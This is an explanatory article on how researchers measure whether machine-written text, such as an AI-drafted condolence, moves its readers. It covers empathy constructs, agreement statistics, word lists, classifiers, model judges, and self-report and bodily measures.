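# Measuring whether machine-written text moves its readers

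## What does it mean for a text to move a reader?

The emotional effect of a text is how reading it changes a person's feelings. Software developers now have a practical reason to measure it, because people turn to language models for comfort and advice. A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next, which lets it reply to almost any request. Surveys cited in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* found that nearly a quarter of American adults and 13% of adolescents have used AI for emotional support or mental health advice.

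Suppose Marta's father died last week, and she gets a message from a colleague: "I'm so sorry about your father. You looked after him for so long, and the house must be very quiet now. There is no right way to get through this week." The colleague had asked a language model for something kind and sent what it wrote.

Someone who thinks that the message "works" could mean any of five things:

- Expressed emotion is the emotion that a text conveys as its writer's or a character's. The words "so sorry" convey sorrow, whatever produced them.
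- Evoked emotion is what Marta herself feels as she reads.
- Perceived empathy is how far a reader or rater judges that the message shows understanding, shared feeling or care. Marta can make that judgement, and so can a stranger paid to score condolences.
- Feeling heard is Marta's own sense of being understood, validated and valued.
- Connection is a relation between Marta and her colleague that goes beyond one reaction to one text. Rapport, a sense of ease and mutual attention, builds up over an exchange, so a single unanswered message can at most begin it.

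### How the five come apart

News headlines show the gap between expressed and evoked emotion. Buechel and Hahn (2022), in *EmoBank*, give the example "Italy defeats France in the World Cup Final". The journalist may have felt nothing, but Italian and French readers will have strong and different feelings. In Marta's week, a hospital email about collecting her father's glasses might overwhelm her even though it contains no emotional words, while the tenth "so sorry" of the day leaves her numb. Buechel and Hahn had paid raters score about 10,000 English sentences for the writer's emotion and, in a separate task, for the reader's. The reader scores were further from neutral. But Buechel and Hahn asked the raters what an *average* reader would feel, not what they felt themselves, so these scores are informed guesses about evoked emotion.

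Expressing emotion doesn't guarantee that a reader will perceive empathy either. If the colleague had written at length about his devastation when his own father died, the message would have been full of sorrow, but only about his own loss. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) count shifting the focus to oneself among the habits that make support fail, along with giving unasked-for advice and dismissing feelings. Cheerful wording can fail too. *Incongruent Positivity* (2025) deals with positive replies that minimise a person's trouble, including grief. By contrast, the message "You were up with him every night since March, so I've taken your Thursday shift" names no emotion, but most people would call it caring.

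Warm wording can also respond to something Marta never said. If she had written that she felt relieved as well as sad, a reply expressing only sorrow would leave her unheard, and a flat "relieved and sad, both at once" might do better. On connection, Radu (2026), in *When Is Emotion "Real"?*, compares the AI-written condolence with the pre-printed sympathy card. A stranger wrote the card's message for nobody in particular, yet signing it is accepted as a gesture of care. The relation seems to rest more on the sending than on the words, since a swindler's letter can be effusive without any relation behind it.

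Marta's feelings are also separate from her opinion of the message. She may cry at the mention of the quiet house and still find the message canned, or think it thoughtful and feel nothing. Being moved is also different from feeling close to the writer. A novel about a dying father can make her weep although she has told the novelist nothing and will never meet him, and she can stay close to a sister whose texts about parking don't move her.

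Unlike the other four, feeling heard requires that the person first have a chance to say something. Roos, Postmes and Koudenburg (2023), in *Feeling heard*, call this voice and list it alongside attention, empathy, respect and common ground as components of feeling heard. Marta said nothing before the condolence arrived, so strictly speaking the message can score very high on perceived empathy without giving her any occasion to feel heard. If she had first typed out her week to a chatbot, its reply could have given her one.

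Feeling heard is harder to separate from perceived empathy. When Roos and colleagues tested their questionnaire on 194 Dutch adults, the five components overlapped so heavily that a single score described the answers well. Yet nearly half of the participants who explained why they had felt heard mentioned effort, such as the other person taking action or solving the problem, which the questionnaire doesn't cover. A bank clerk who promptly closes the dead man's account might make Marta feel heard without showing sympathy or moving her. Feeling heard doesn't require a lasting connection, since one-off contacts with a helpdesk, a bank or the police made up about 13% of the conversations in which people had felt heard. A connection doesn't ensure it either, as some participants recalled friends and family who had not heard them.

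That leaves perceived empathy and connection. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* is an experimental paper whose title states its finding. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) offers a possible reason. It proposes that human empathy changes what people expect about closeness and future commitment. If so, Marta reads the message partly as evidence about whether her colleague will still be there in the spring. An old friend who says the wrong thing at the funeral may be rated low on empathy but still give her better evidence of future commitment.

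### The trouble with "empathy"

Perceived empathy is the most common of the five in research on machine-written support, but "empathy" is an unusually ambiguous word. The psychologist Mark Davis and his co-authors address this in *What we talk about when we talk about empathy*, a paper in press in 2026. According to the Association for Psychological Science, they identify two recurring mistakes. The "jingle fallacy" is to assume that two different processes are the same because they share a name. For example, catching someone's mood, taking their perspective and caring about their welfare are all called "empathy". The "jangle fallacy" occurs when researchers give different names to what is essentially one process.

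Davis and his co-authors would use "empathy" only for the whole subject, which they call the empathy universe, and use narrower terms when making a claim. Perspective taking means building an internal model of another person's thoughts or feelings. Vicarious affect is a feeling someone has because they observe a similar feeling in another person. Sympathy, or compassion, is concern for another person's well-being and a desire to relieve their suffering.

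Kumar and colleagues also divide empathy into three, and their "motivational empathy", meaning care for the other person and a willingness to put effort into their well-being, looks very much like what Davis calls sympathy, which would make the two terms a jangle. The word "empathy" is also a jingle, because it names both what a sender feels and what a reader sees in a message, and these are different quantities. In their experiment, 968 people tried to console a language model that played someone in trouble. Participants reported feeling empathy but often failed to put it into words, and how empathic they considered themselves in general had no relation to how well they communicated it.

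The Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) describes a study that found little consensus among researchers or ordinary people on what "empathy" means. This matters for any score based on asking raters "how empathic is this message?", because two raters can give Marta's condolence the same number for different reasons. In *The Practical Impacts of Theoretical Constructs on Empathy Modeling*, Lahnala, Welch and colleagues adapted empathy models to tasks based on different theories of empathy and found that the definitions significantly affected performance.

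### Describing a feeling

Researchers describe evoked emotion in two main ways. The first uses named categories, and the best-known list is the psychologist Paul Ekman's six basic emotions: joy, anger, sadness, fear, disgust and surprise. The second rates a feeling on a few numerical scales. Valence is how pleasant the feeling is, arousal is how activated the person is, and dominance is how much in control the person feels. Marta's grief on a quiet evening might rate low on all three. If she becomes furious with the hospital, valence stays low, arousal rises sharply, and dominance probably rises too. Raters often use the Self-Assessment Manikin, which lets them pick from rows of cartoon figures instead of putting a feeling into words.

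It is hard to guess how the two vocabularies correspond. The survey *Computational Storytelling and Emotions* (2022) cites a finding that words for joy have lower arousal on average than words for sadness, and that words for anger and fear have higher arousal than both. Buechel and Hahn converted automatically from the three scales to Ekman's categories. The results tracked human ratings well for joy and sadness but poorly for disgust and surprise, the two categories on which human raters had also agreed least.

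Psychologists don't agree on a list of emotion categories, so studies that use different lists are hard to compare. The scales avoid this problem, but they handle mixed feelings badly. If the message leaves Marta both consoled and bereft, she may mark the middle of the valence scale, just as someone who felt nothing would.

Affective computing is the field that brings such measurements into computing. "Affect" here means feeling in the broad sense, including moods. Rosalind Picard defined the field in *Affective Computing*, a 1995 technical report from the MIT Media Lab, as computing that relates to, arises from or influences emotion. Her book of the same title followed in 1997. Picard (2010) recalled that when she first read the psychology of emotion, she found more than a hundred definitions of emotion, and that nearly all researchers relied on questionnaires they knew to be unreliable.

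### Reliability, validity and the numbers

Someone could measure how comforting a message is to Marta by counting the word "sorry" in it. Programs that score a text by adding up ratings for its words are a more refined version of this method. The count is perfectly reliable, meaning consistent across raters or occasions, because anyone who counts on any day gets the same number. But it has almost no validity, which is the extent to which a measure captures what it is said to capture. Asking Marta how comforted she feels, from 1 to 9, is much more valid, though she might answer 6 at breakfast and 3 at midnight.

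Validity also depends on what one wants to know. A French trial that Cortegiani reviewed in *When written words are not helpful…* followed 242 people who had lost a relative in intensive care, some of whom were randomly assigned to receive a handwritten condolence letter from the doctor and nurse in charge. In interviews for *It Was the Only Thing I Could Hold Onto, But…* (2017), recipients described feeling supported but also having doubts, and some described reliving the trauma. After a month, the two groups did not differ reliably on a standard questionnaire for anxiety and depression. After six months, the letter group scored worse, with a median of 13 against 10, and 52% of it had symptoms related to post-traumatic stress, against 37% of the others. Asking recipients whether they felt supported may therefore be a valid way to measure support but a misleading way to measure recovery.

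The same two demands apply to a model judge, which is a language model prompted to rate text in place of a person. Kumar and colleagues used one to score their participants' replies for six habits, three helpful and three harmful. They then checked whether the model's scores matched human preferences by asking people to choose the more empathic of two conversations.

Most such checks rely on a few statistics. Correlation, written r, describes how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It runs from −1 (one rises exactly as the other falls) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. Roos and colleagues found a moderate correlation of .38 between feeling heard and having a good relationship with the other person, and one of .08 between feeling heard and having known that person beforehand, which they could not distinguish from zero. Correlation ignores differences in overall level. If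 one rater scores three messages 2, 4 and 6 and another scores them 5, 7 and 9, r is 1 even though the raters disagree on every score.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, can take that disagreement into account. In its "absolute agreement" form it is the share of all the variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between the texts:

ICC = T / (T + R + E)

T is the variance between texts, R is the variance between generous and stingy raters, and E is the remaining variance. The ICC for the two raters above is only .47. Averaging the scores of k raters divides R and E by k, so the denominator becomes T + (R + E)/k and the ICC rises, to .64 for these two raters.

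Real panels can do worse. In *LitArc-Bench* (Su, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 81 adults rated their feelings after each of seven segments of short literary excerpts in Chinese. With about eleven readers per excerpt, the typical ICC of the averaged ratings was .53 for valence, .35 for dominance and .26 for arousal. Even an average over eleven readers is therefore an unreliable measure of how activated people feel after each segment.

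Buechel and Hahn reported higher agreement among readers, with correlations of .74 for valence, .60 for arousal and .57 for dominance. But they compared each rater with an average that included the rater's own score, which raises the correlations. Su and colleagues left each reader out of the average and got .52, .27 and .33. The texts and instructions also differed, so the method explains only part of the gap.

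Kappa measures how far people agree when sorting things into categories, correcting for chance agreement. Suppose two people label 100 condolences "warm" or "cold", each calls 90 of them warm, and they agree on 90. Labelling at random in those proportions would produce agreement on 82. Kappa is the achieved share of the possible improvement over chance, (90 − 82)/(100 − 82), or .44. Weighted kappa extends this to ordered scores by penalising large disagreements more than small ones. In a common version the penalty is the square of the distance, so on a five-point scale confusing a 1 with a 5 is penalised sixteen times as heavily as confusing a 4 with a 5.

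Cohen's d is a standardised difference between two groups, calculated by dividing the gap between their average scores by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), raters gave human-written replies an average of 3.71 for empathy and replies by the model GPT-4 Turbo 4.18, a d of 0.39. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen machine reply scores higher than a randomly chosen human one about 61% of the time. Hedges' g lowers d slightly, because d tends to be too high in small samples. The correction is about 4% with twenty people in total and negligible with several hundred.

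## Can a program tell from the text what a reader will feel?

A program that predicts feelings from the text alone can check every message a chatbot sends, which no panel of human readers could do. The three main methods are word lists, which give each word a fixed emotion score; trained classifiers or regressors, which learn from texts that people have labelled; and model judges, which give a rating in response to a prompt. The best programs predict fairly well how the average reader's feelings rise and fall, especially for valence, but they are much less accurate for a particular reader.

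### Adding up the words

Suppose Marta's colleague had written: "I am so sorry your father died. He was proud of you." A word list with valence scores from 1 (very unpleasant) to 9 (very pleasant) might contain four of these words. With the illustrative scores sorry 3, father 7, died 2 and proud 8, the program ignores the unlisted words and averages the rest:

(3 + 7 + 2 + 8) / 4 = 5

Five is the middle of the scale, so the message counts as neutral. The colleague could instead have written "Cheer up! Enjoy the sunshine and smile." If cheer, enjoy, sunshine and smile each have a score of 8, so does the message, and a program that picks the higher-scoring message would send Marta this one. The individual word scores are reasonable, since "died" is an unpleasant word, but a condolence that acknowledges the death will usually contain something like it.

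Real lists are large. The psychologist Amy Warriner and her co-authors collected ratings for nearly 14,000 English words. *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* (2024) reports that in these ratings "happiness" and "vacation" score about 8.5 for valence, while "grain", "calm" and "dull" are among the lowest for arousal. *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (2025) covers valence, arousal and dominance for more than 55,000 words and phrases. But a program using a longer list still adds up words one at a time.

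Programmers often add rules for negation. *Music and art* (2025), a study of people's responses to artworks and music, reverses a word's valence if a word like "not" precedes it and leaves its arousal unchanged. On a 1 to 9 scale, reversing a score means subtracting it from 10, so "not proud" gets 2 instead of 8. "I am so sorry your father died. He was not proud of you" then averages 3.5. The score correctly falls, but a drop of a point and a half hardly reflects how cruel the message has become. The rule can also raise a score for the wrong reason. Marta might find "He did not die alone" the most comforting sentence in the message, but the rule changes "die" from 2 to 8, even though the father still died, and leaves "alone" with its low score.

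Context can make a word's score wrong even without a "not". Saif Mohammad, who built several of the standard lists, explains in *Practical and Ethical Considerations in the Effective use of Emotion and Sentiment* (2020) that an entry mostly reflects a word's most common sense. If raters had exams in mind when they scored "passed", its score will be wrong for "your father passed on Tuesday". He also warns that the scores are relative. In lists built by asking raters to compare words, a higher score means "more pleasant than", and the midpoint doesn't necessarily separate pleasant words from unpleasant ones, so such a list doesn't justify calling the condolence "neutral". Mohammad advises against drawing any conclusion about a single sentence from the scores of its words.

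The text doesn't contain the reader's situation. If Marta's father spent thirty years telling her that she was a disappointment, "He was proud of you" may hurt, or strike her as a lie. If she had waited all her life to hear it, it may be the one line she remembers. The line scores 5 in both cases. The lists' makers also didn't set out to measure evoked emotion. Mohammad asked raters how speakers of the language perceive a word, not what it evoked in the raters themselves, and found that raters agreed with each other more when he asked it that way.

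Word lists work better on large collections, where errors in opposite directions cancel out. *Emotion Granularity from Text* (2024) cites tests in which word-list curves of emotion over time matched curves based on human labels with an accuracy of at least .9 when each point pooled 100 or more texts. *Affect, Body, Cognition, Demographics, and Emotion* (2025) also recommends word lists for trends and comparisons but rates them as less accurate than neural models on single sentences. But pooling doesn't remove errors that all go in the same direction. A thousand condolences will still score lower than a thousand holiday adverts, because the word "died" lowers the score of nearly every condolence.

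Even the writer's feelings are hard to recover from a text. *Manipulating emotions for ground truth emotion analysis* (2020) induced positive or negative emotions in people and compared the language they used with how happy they said they felt. Most of the word-list measures explained between 27% and 31% of the variance in reported happiness, and one well-known list explained only 16%. Explaining 31% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about .55. Marta didn't write the condolence, so its wording is less direct evidence of her feelings than a diary entry of her own would be.

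### Learning from labelled texts

A classifier sorts texts into categories such as joy or grief, and a regressor outputs a number on a scale such as valence. Both learn from thousands of texts that people have labeled. The program converts each text into numbers, multiplies them by weights to produce a prediction, and adjusts the weights to bring the prediction closer to the human label. It repeats this many times. Given a new text, a trained classifier outputs a probability for each emotion.

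The simplest classifiers count words and learn a weight for each one. This produces something much like a word list, but with scores learned from whole labelled texts instead of ratings of isolated words. Other classifiers start from a language model such as BERT, which represents each word as a set of numbers that depend on the surrounding words, so "passed" gets different numbers in "passed away" and "passed the exam".

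Alvarez-Gonzalez, Kaltenbrunner and Gómez (2021), in *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection*, compared these approaches on a standard training set, *GoEmotions* (2020). It holds about 58,000 Reddit comments with labels for 27 emotions plus "neutral". They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision (the share of the program's labels that are right) with recall (the share of the human labels that the program finds):

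F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best BERT classifier had a precision of .53 and a recall of .62, which gives an F1 of .57. A classifier that only counted words reached an F1 of .53. Context helped surprisingly little, perhaps because, as Alvarez-Gonzalez and colleagues suggest, individual words carry much of the emotional information in such comments. This fits the pattern in *GoEmotions*, where raters agreed most on emotions with tell-tale words, such as "thanks" for gratitude and "lol" for amusement. They agreed poorly on grief, the emotion that matters most here, so a classifier has little consistent evidence to learn it from.

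The labels also record the emotion that readers thought a comment expressed, not what they felt when reading it. Researchers often call them "reader" labels because readers supplied them. A classifier trained on such labels might correctly mark the condolence as sad and caring without predicting its effect on Marta.

Alvarez-Gonzalez and colleagues also trained classifiers on posts from Vent, a social network whose users tag their own messages with emotions. They asked five people to guess the writer's tag for each of 2,640 posts. The classifier reached an F1 of .18 and the human readers .15, both low because there were 88 emotions to choose from. The classifier's score rose to .25 when it was compared with the human guesses instead, even though it had been trained only on writers' tags. The emotion a text conventionally conveys is easier to predict than what its writer felt, and probably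 also easier to predict than what its reader will feel.

To predict what readers will feel, a program needs training data about readers, such as the EmoBank sentences introduced earlier. For each sentence, Buechel and Hahn collected five ratings of the writer's emotion and five of the reader's on each of three scales, valence, arousal and dominance. The sentences came from headlines, blogs, essays, fiction, letters, newspapers and travel guides. Averaged over the three scales, a rater's scores correlated .605 with the pooled scores for the writer and .634 with those for the reader. So people rated the reader's emotion at least as consistently as the writer's.

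Buechel and Hahn asked EmoBank's raters how an average reader would feel, partly so that they could exclude careless workers on more objective grounds, since nobody can mark a person's own feelings as wrong. Like Mohammad's instruction for single words, this moved the question away from the rater's own reaction. The resulting ratings are easier to check, but a regressor trained on them predicts what paid raters believe about readers in general. Those beliefs may be accurate, but EmoBank has no first-person reports to test them against.

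The data clean-up also matters for grief. Buechel and Hahn deleted every rating that gave the lowest score on all three scales, about 10% of the total. They thought this combination was psychologically improbable and suspected that most of these raters were clicking through without reading. They were probably right about most of them, but Marta's grief on a quiet evening could get the same rating.

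### Prompting a language model for a rating

A model judge needs no labelled examples. The researcher writes a prompt that defines the scales, adds the text and asks the model for ratings. The same technique can produce ratings of empathy. The obvious way to test ratings of evoked emotion is to compare them with those of human readers.

*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on 2,000 EmoBank sentences with four small models, each of which answered 40 times per sentence. Correlations with the human averages ranged from .49 to .67 for valence, but only from .19 to .34 for arousal and dominance. The tasks differed slightly, since the researchers asked the models how the text "makes you feel as a reader", whereas the human raters had judged how an average reader would feel.

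The choice of statistic also changes which model looks best. Qwen3-8B had the smallest average error, .41 points on the five-point scale, but also the lowest correlation for valence, .49. GPT-5.4-mini had a larger error, .51, but the highest correlation, .67. Qwen3-8B's ratings varied about half as much as the human ones. When most sentences are fairly neutral, ratings near 3 are usually close to the human ratings, but they don't help identify the sentences that will upset a reader.

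Inoshita and colleagues also asked the models which emotions Reddit comments from *GoEmotions* expressed. The models' answers agreed well with the human labels for gratitude, with rank correlations from .63 to .76, and poorly for grief, with .10 to .22, though the sample included only 23 grief comments. Across all 28 categories, agreement tended to be higher for emotions that have characteristic words, so a model judge can share some of the weakness of a word list. An older, smaller classifier came much closer to the spread of human labels than any of the four prompted models. It had the advantage of being trained on comments from the same collection, but any developer with good labels can train a classifier in the same way.

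The correlations can be much higher. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) had five models rate words and pictures that large groups of people had rated in earlier studies. On a standard set of English words, GPT-4o's ratings correlated .90 with the human averages for valence and .79 for arousal. For separate emotions such as happiness and fear, the correlations ranged from .89 to .93. Arousal was again the weakest scale overall.

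These results are compatible with the EmoBank ones. Single words range from delightful to horrifying, so they are easy to rank, while EmoBank's sentences cluster around the middle of the scale. The human averages for words are also less noisy because they come from many more people than EmoBank's five raters. And because the word ratings date from 1999, some of them may have been in the models' training text. Even if a model rates "father" and "died" accurately, it may not rate the condolence accurately. The next test therefore has to use connected text and readers who report their own feelings.

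### Following readers through a story

Su and colleagues ran such a test with LitArc-Bench, the study introduced earlier in which 81 adults from two classes at a Beijing university rated their own feelings after each of seven segments of a literary excerpt in Chinese. The 39 excerpts are typically about 750 characters long. Nine were originally in Chinese, and 30 are translations, mostly from English. The readers used scales from 1 to 9 and were told not to read ahead or change earlier answers. Su and colleagues averaged the 9,020 ratings into a curve of seven points for each scale and excerpt.

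Three recent models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then did the same task under the same restriction. Each model gave three ratings for a segment before receiving the next one. For each excerpt, Su and colleagues correlated each model's curve with the average human curve.

A program can predict part of a curve without understanding the passage, because many stories build up in a similar way and emotional words provide further clues. High correlations alone would therefore have proved little, so Su and colleagues added two simple controls. The position control predicts that an excerpt's curve will follow the average of the other 38, without using the excerpt's text. The word-list control averages the scores of the listed words in each segment. The table shows the median correlation within an excerpt.

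| Source of the curve | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position alone | .167 | .470 | .268 |
| Word list alone | .259 | .252 | not available |
| One reader, against the other readers | .516 | .274 | .330 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | .725 | .607 | .618 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | .636 | .628 | .490 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | .629 | .573 | .416 |

A segment's position alone correlates with arousal at r = .470. Readers' average arousal rose from 5.03 after the first segment to 5.71 after the sixth, so anyone who guesses that tension builds will often be right without reading the text. A model's .6 for arousal is therefore much less impressive than it looks. But for valence, neither control comes close to the models.

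For a stricter comparison, Su and colleagues picked out the steps between segments where readers' average feeling changed by at least half a point in the opposite direction to the position control's prediction. The models got the direction right on 69% to 76% of 58 such steps for valence, 61% to 68% of 41 for arousal and 53% to 67% of 43 for dominance. The lowest dominance score, 23 out of 43, is close to chance. A word list can also predict the wrong direction, for example when a danger passes in a sentence full of frightening words or a cheerful announcement carries a threat. On steps where the word list was wrong, the models were right 61% to 68% of the time for valence and 54% to 73% for arousal.

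Su and colleagues also checked whether a model's curve was specific to its excerpt. They removed from each human curve the part that the controls could predict, then compared the model's curve with what remained of each of the 39. The correct excerpt matched clearly better than a typical wrong one for every model and scale, but it was the best match in only 3 to 8 of the 39 cases, compared with one expected by chance. The models' curves therefore reflect something specific to each passage, but usually not enough to identify it.

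The evidence is strongest for valence. Su and colleagues combined position and word list into one control and accounted for chance variation in their sample of readers and excerpts. The models still predicted valence clearly better than the control did. They also did better on arousal, but that difference could have been due to chance.

The models also had a scale bias. GPT-5.6-sol's ratings were on average .71 points below the readers' for valence, .44 for arousal and .69 for dominance, so it predicted that readers would feel worse, calmer and less in control than they reported. The combined control tracked the rises and falls in readers' ratings much less well, but its predictions were closer to the actual numbers than any model's. Its typical error was .71 for valence and .49 for arousal, against 1.29 and 1.04 for GPT-5.6-sol. The comparison is partly unfair, because the control had learned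 the students' usual ratings from the other excerpts and the models had seen none.

Marta's colleague might find a model judge useful for locating the line in a long letter where the mood drops. But the judge's scores would be a poor basis for a rule such as "send only if valence is above 5" unless someone had first corrected them against real readers' ratings.

So the models' ratings track part of the average reader's response, and for valence, story position and emotional words don't fully explain the match. It is uncertain how far this holds elsewhere, because the readers came from one university, the texts were literary, and the models may have recognised some well-known works. Each model rated each excerpt only once, so the figures don't show how much its ratings would change on a second run. The study didn't test texts in other languages or machine-written messages.

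### The average reader and Marta

GPT-5.6-sol's curve was closer to the group average than a typical reader's curve was on 69% of the excerpts for valence, 82% for arousal and 79% for dominance. An individual rating combines the text's effect on people in general with what is particular to one person, while a program that aims at the average has no personal reaction to move it away from that average. The result therefore doesn't show that the model understands readers better than readers do.

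Readers respond differently to the same text, which limits how well any program that uses only the text can predict individual ratings. The highest possible correlation is the square root of the share of the ratings' variance that comes from differences between texts. If that share is half, with the rest coming from differences between readers and their moods, the limit is √0.5, or about 0.71. If it is a quarter, the limit is 0.5. Even a program that predicted each text's average rating perfectly could predict a particular reader's rating poorly. A better program could exceed the limit only if it also had information about the reader, such as their family history.

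Running a model many times, as if each run were a different reader, is a poor way to find out which texts will divide readers, such as a condolence that would console one mourner and offend another. Ogg and colleagues ran each model twenty times, and the ratings always varied less than those of the human participants. Inoshita and colleagues found that the spread of a model's repeated answers correlated only weakly (.20 to .24) with how much people disagreed about a comment.

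Most research on how well outsiders can judge a person's feelings from text studies the writer's feelings, since writers can report what they felt. *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective* (Tak and Gratch, 2024) used 1,200 accounts of emotional events, rated by their writers and by five readers. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, GPT-4's ratings of how pleasant the event was agreed .91 with the readers' average ratings and .80 with the writers' ratings. The readers' average ratings agreed .81 with the writers', so GPT-4 judged how pleasant the event was for the writer about as well as a small panel of strangers did.

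Later studies had similar results. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared people's labels for their own emotions with labels from outside annotators, both human and model. Agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0 to .45 for both groups, and models did better on most emotions. In *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026), which used social media posts, models also guessed the author's emotion better than individual readers did, and a majority vote of the readers was hardly more accurate than a single reader. But a model can outperform a stranger and still often be wrong. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (Shu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) found that models still had difficulty matching the emotions people disclose about themselves.

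Marta's case is probably harder. Someone who describes a bad day leaves traces of the feeling in the text, but the condolence was written by her colleague or a machine, so it contains none of Marta's own words.

### Recognising an emotion and writing one

Machine-written text poses its own problems for a model judge. *REGARD* (2026) compared two model judges with human raters on 300 machine-written responses in Russian. For a response about Uzbeks in Kazakhstan, the judges gave an average valence of .90 on a scale from 0 to 1, while people gave .43. The wording was diplomatic, and people perceived ambivalence in it. For a response about the 1992 elections in Tajikistan, the judges rated dominance at .10 and people rated it at .80. *REGARD* selected these cases for their large disagreements, so they don't show how common such disagreements are. Still, machine-written condolences are often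 diplomatic too, and a judge that mistakes diplomatic wording for a pleasant effect would overrate them.

In *Disentangling Emotion Understanding and Generation in Large Language Models*, Jafari, Lefever and Hoste (2026) tested whether a developer who wants a model to write moving messages can safely pick the one that best recognises emotion in existing texts. They used transcripts of YouTube monologues, such as book and film reviews, labelled for seven emotions. Five models rewrote each transcript to remove the emotion, then rewrote the neutral version to convey the original emotion again without naming it. Human annotators labelled 1,385 of the results, five to each text.

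This allowed Jafari and colleagues to measure four abilities separately. They tested how well a model recognised the emotion in the original transcripts and in the rewritten ones, taking the human labels as correct. They also tested how often people perceived the emotion the model was supposed to convey, and how often the model recognised that emotion in its own text. Across the five models, the three recognition scores had an average correlation of .95 with one another. The score for conveying emotion to people had a lower average correlation with these three, .73.

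With only five models, these correlations are very imprecise. A figure of .73 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −.4 to nearly 1. GPT-4o-mini recognised emotions in the original transcripts better than Llama-3.1-8B (an F1 of .34 against .29), but Llama-3.1-8B scored higher when the two models had to write (.65 against .60).

A model can also overrate how well its own writing conveys an emotion. GPT-4.1 wrote 68 texts meant to convey contentment. When Jafari and colleagues later asked it to label them, it recognised contentment in 46, but human annotators did so in only 32. Of 22 texts meant to convey disgust, GPT-4.1 recognised it in 19 and the annotators in 15. For neutral texts the error ran the other way, with people accepting more of them as neutral than GPT-4.1 did. In either case, a developer who relied on the model's own labels would have misjudged how people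 perceived the texts.

The annotators named the emotion that each text conveyed, so even a program with a perfect score on this test would need to be checked against readers' own reports of what they felt.

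## How can a reader's reaction be measured directly?

A researcher who wants to know how the condolence affected Marta can ask her, record her physical responses while she reads, or watch what she does afterwards. These measures often give different results, and sometimes they should, because she might feel comforted without any change in her heart rate and never write back.

### Asking the reader

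The Self-Assessment Manikin has readers give only three ratings, one each for valence, arousal and dominance. Mood scales have them rate feelings by name. Argasiński (2026), in *The Machine Can Say It but Cannot Hear It*, used both in a virtual-reality experiment. Participants picked manikin figures on nine-point scales and rated anger, fear, guilt, joy, love and sadness from 1 to 7. On the named scales, a reader could report mixed feelings by giving both sadness and love a 6.

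If a reader whose father has died reports a sadness of 6 after reading a text, the main cause is his death. Researchers therefore ask readers to rate their feelings before and after reading, and analyse the change. They also need a comparison group that reads something else, because feelings drift over ten minutes anyway.

Small differences in wording determine what a rating measures. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), raters gave the intensity of each emotion they "would assign" to a text, because the goal was to measure the emotion conveyed rather than the one elicited. To measure elicited emotion, a researcher has to ask readers how they feel now.

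Measuring feeling heard or connection takes a longer questionnaire, such as the one by Roos and colleagues, described earlier, for feeling heard. The psychologist Godfrey Barrett-Lennard published his Relationship Inventory in 1962 for use in psychotherapy. Clients rate statements about their therapist from −3 to +3, with no neutral point. The statements cover the therapist's regard for the client, how unconditional that regard is, empathic understanding, and congruence (roughly, being genuine). Someone who has read only one message has little basis for answering most of these. Congruence is also strange to rate in a chatbot, because it concerns whether outward behaviour matches inner experience.

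In *Empathetic Conversational Agents*, Saffaryazdi, Gunasekaran and colleagues (2025) used a 19-statement questionnaire to measure people's rapport with a "digital human", an animated face that talks. One statement was "I felt accepted and respected". Another was reversed, so that people who agreed with it were reporting low rapport: "I did not want to get along with" the digital human. Reversed statements help to expose people who agree with everything.

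Politeness is harder to detect. Marta is unlikely to tell her colleague that his message didn't move her, and some people are just as considerate towards software. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that coached people to be more active. One participant had been afraid to criticise it in case "the bot would be mad at me". An anonymous form that clearly goes to someone other than the writer should reduce this fear, though it won't stop people from being kind.

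Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find. In Saffaryazdi and colleagues' study, 23 participants each talked to both a neutral and an empathetic digital human, and after each conversation rated how empathetic it had been. Anyone who noticed that only one of the faces reacted could have worked out the study's purpose. If each person sees only one version, they can't compare the two, but differences between people then add noise, so the study needs more participants.

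Ratings can also bunch at the top of the scale. In the coaching trial, average intention to follow the advice was between 4.2 and 4.4 out of 5 for every version of the chatbot. Someone who gives the first version a 5 can't rate a better version higher. A scale with finer steps helps only a little, because someone willing to choose the maximum will choose it on any scale.

The timing of ratings also matters. A single rating at the end depends on what the reader remembers, and a brief feeling may have passed by then. Su and colleagues reduced this delay by collecting ratings after each segment of a literary excerpt, but this interrupted the story six times.

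### Recording the body

Bodily signals don't depend on what a reader is willing to say. Sensors can record them without interrupting the reading, but the signals are hard to interpret.

Skin conductance is the most common measure. Sweat makes skin conduct electricity better, and electrodes on the fingers pick up the change. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), an eye-tracking study of people reading language models' responses, placed electrodes on the tips of the index and middle fingers of each participant's non-dominant hand. The signal has a level that drifts over minutes and brief peaks that typically follow an event by a few seconds. To link a peak to a sentence, a researcher must also know when the reader reached that sentence, which is one reason to combine the electrodes with eye tracking.

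The sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action, controls the sweat glands. It becomes more active in fear, fury and delight, so skin conductance tracks arousal but can't show whether the feeling is pleasant. Marta's skin conductance may rise just as much whether the line "He was proud of you" consoles her or strikes her as a lie. The signal doesn't identify a particular threat either. The *Systematic Review of Studies on Subliminal Exposure to Phobic Stimuli* describes an experiment in which phobia-related words such as "spider" changed skin conductance, but generally threatening words such as "murder" had a similar effect.

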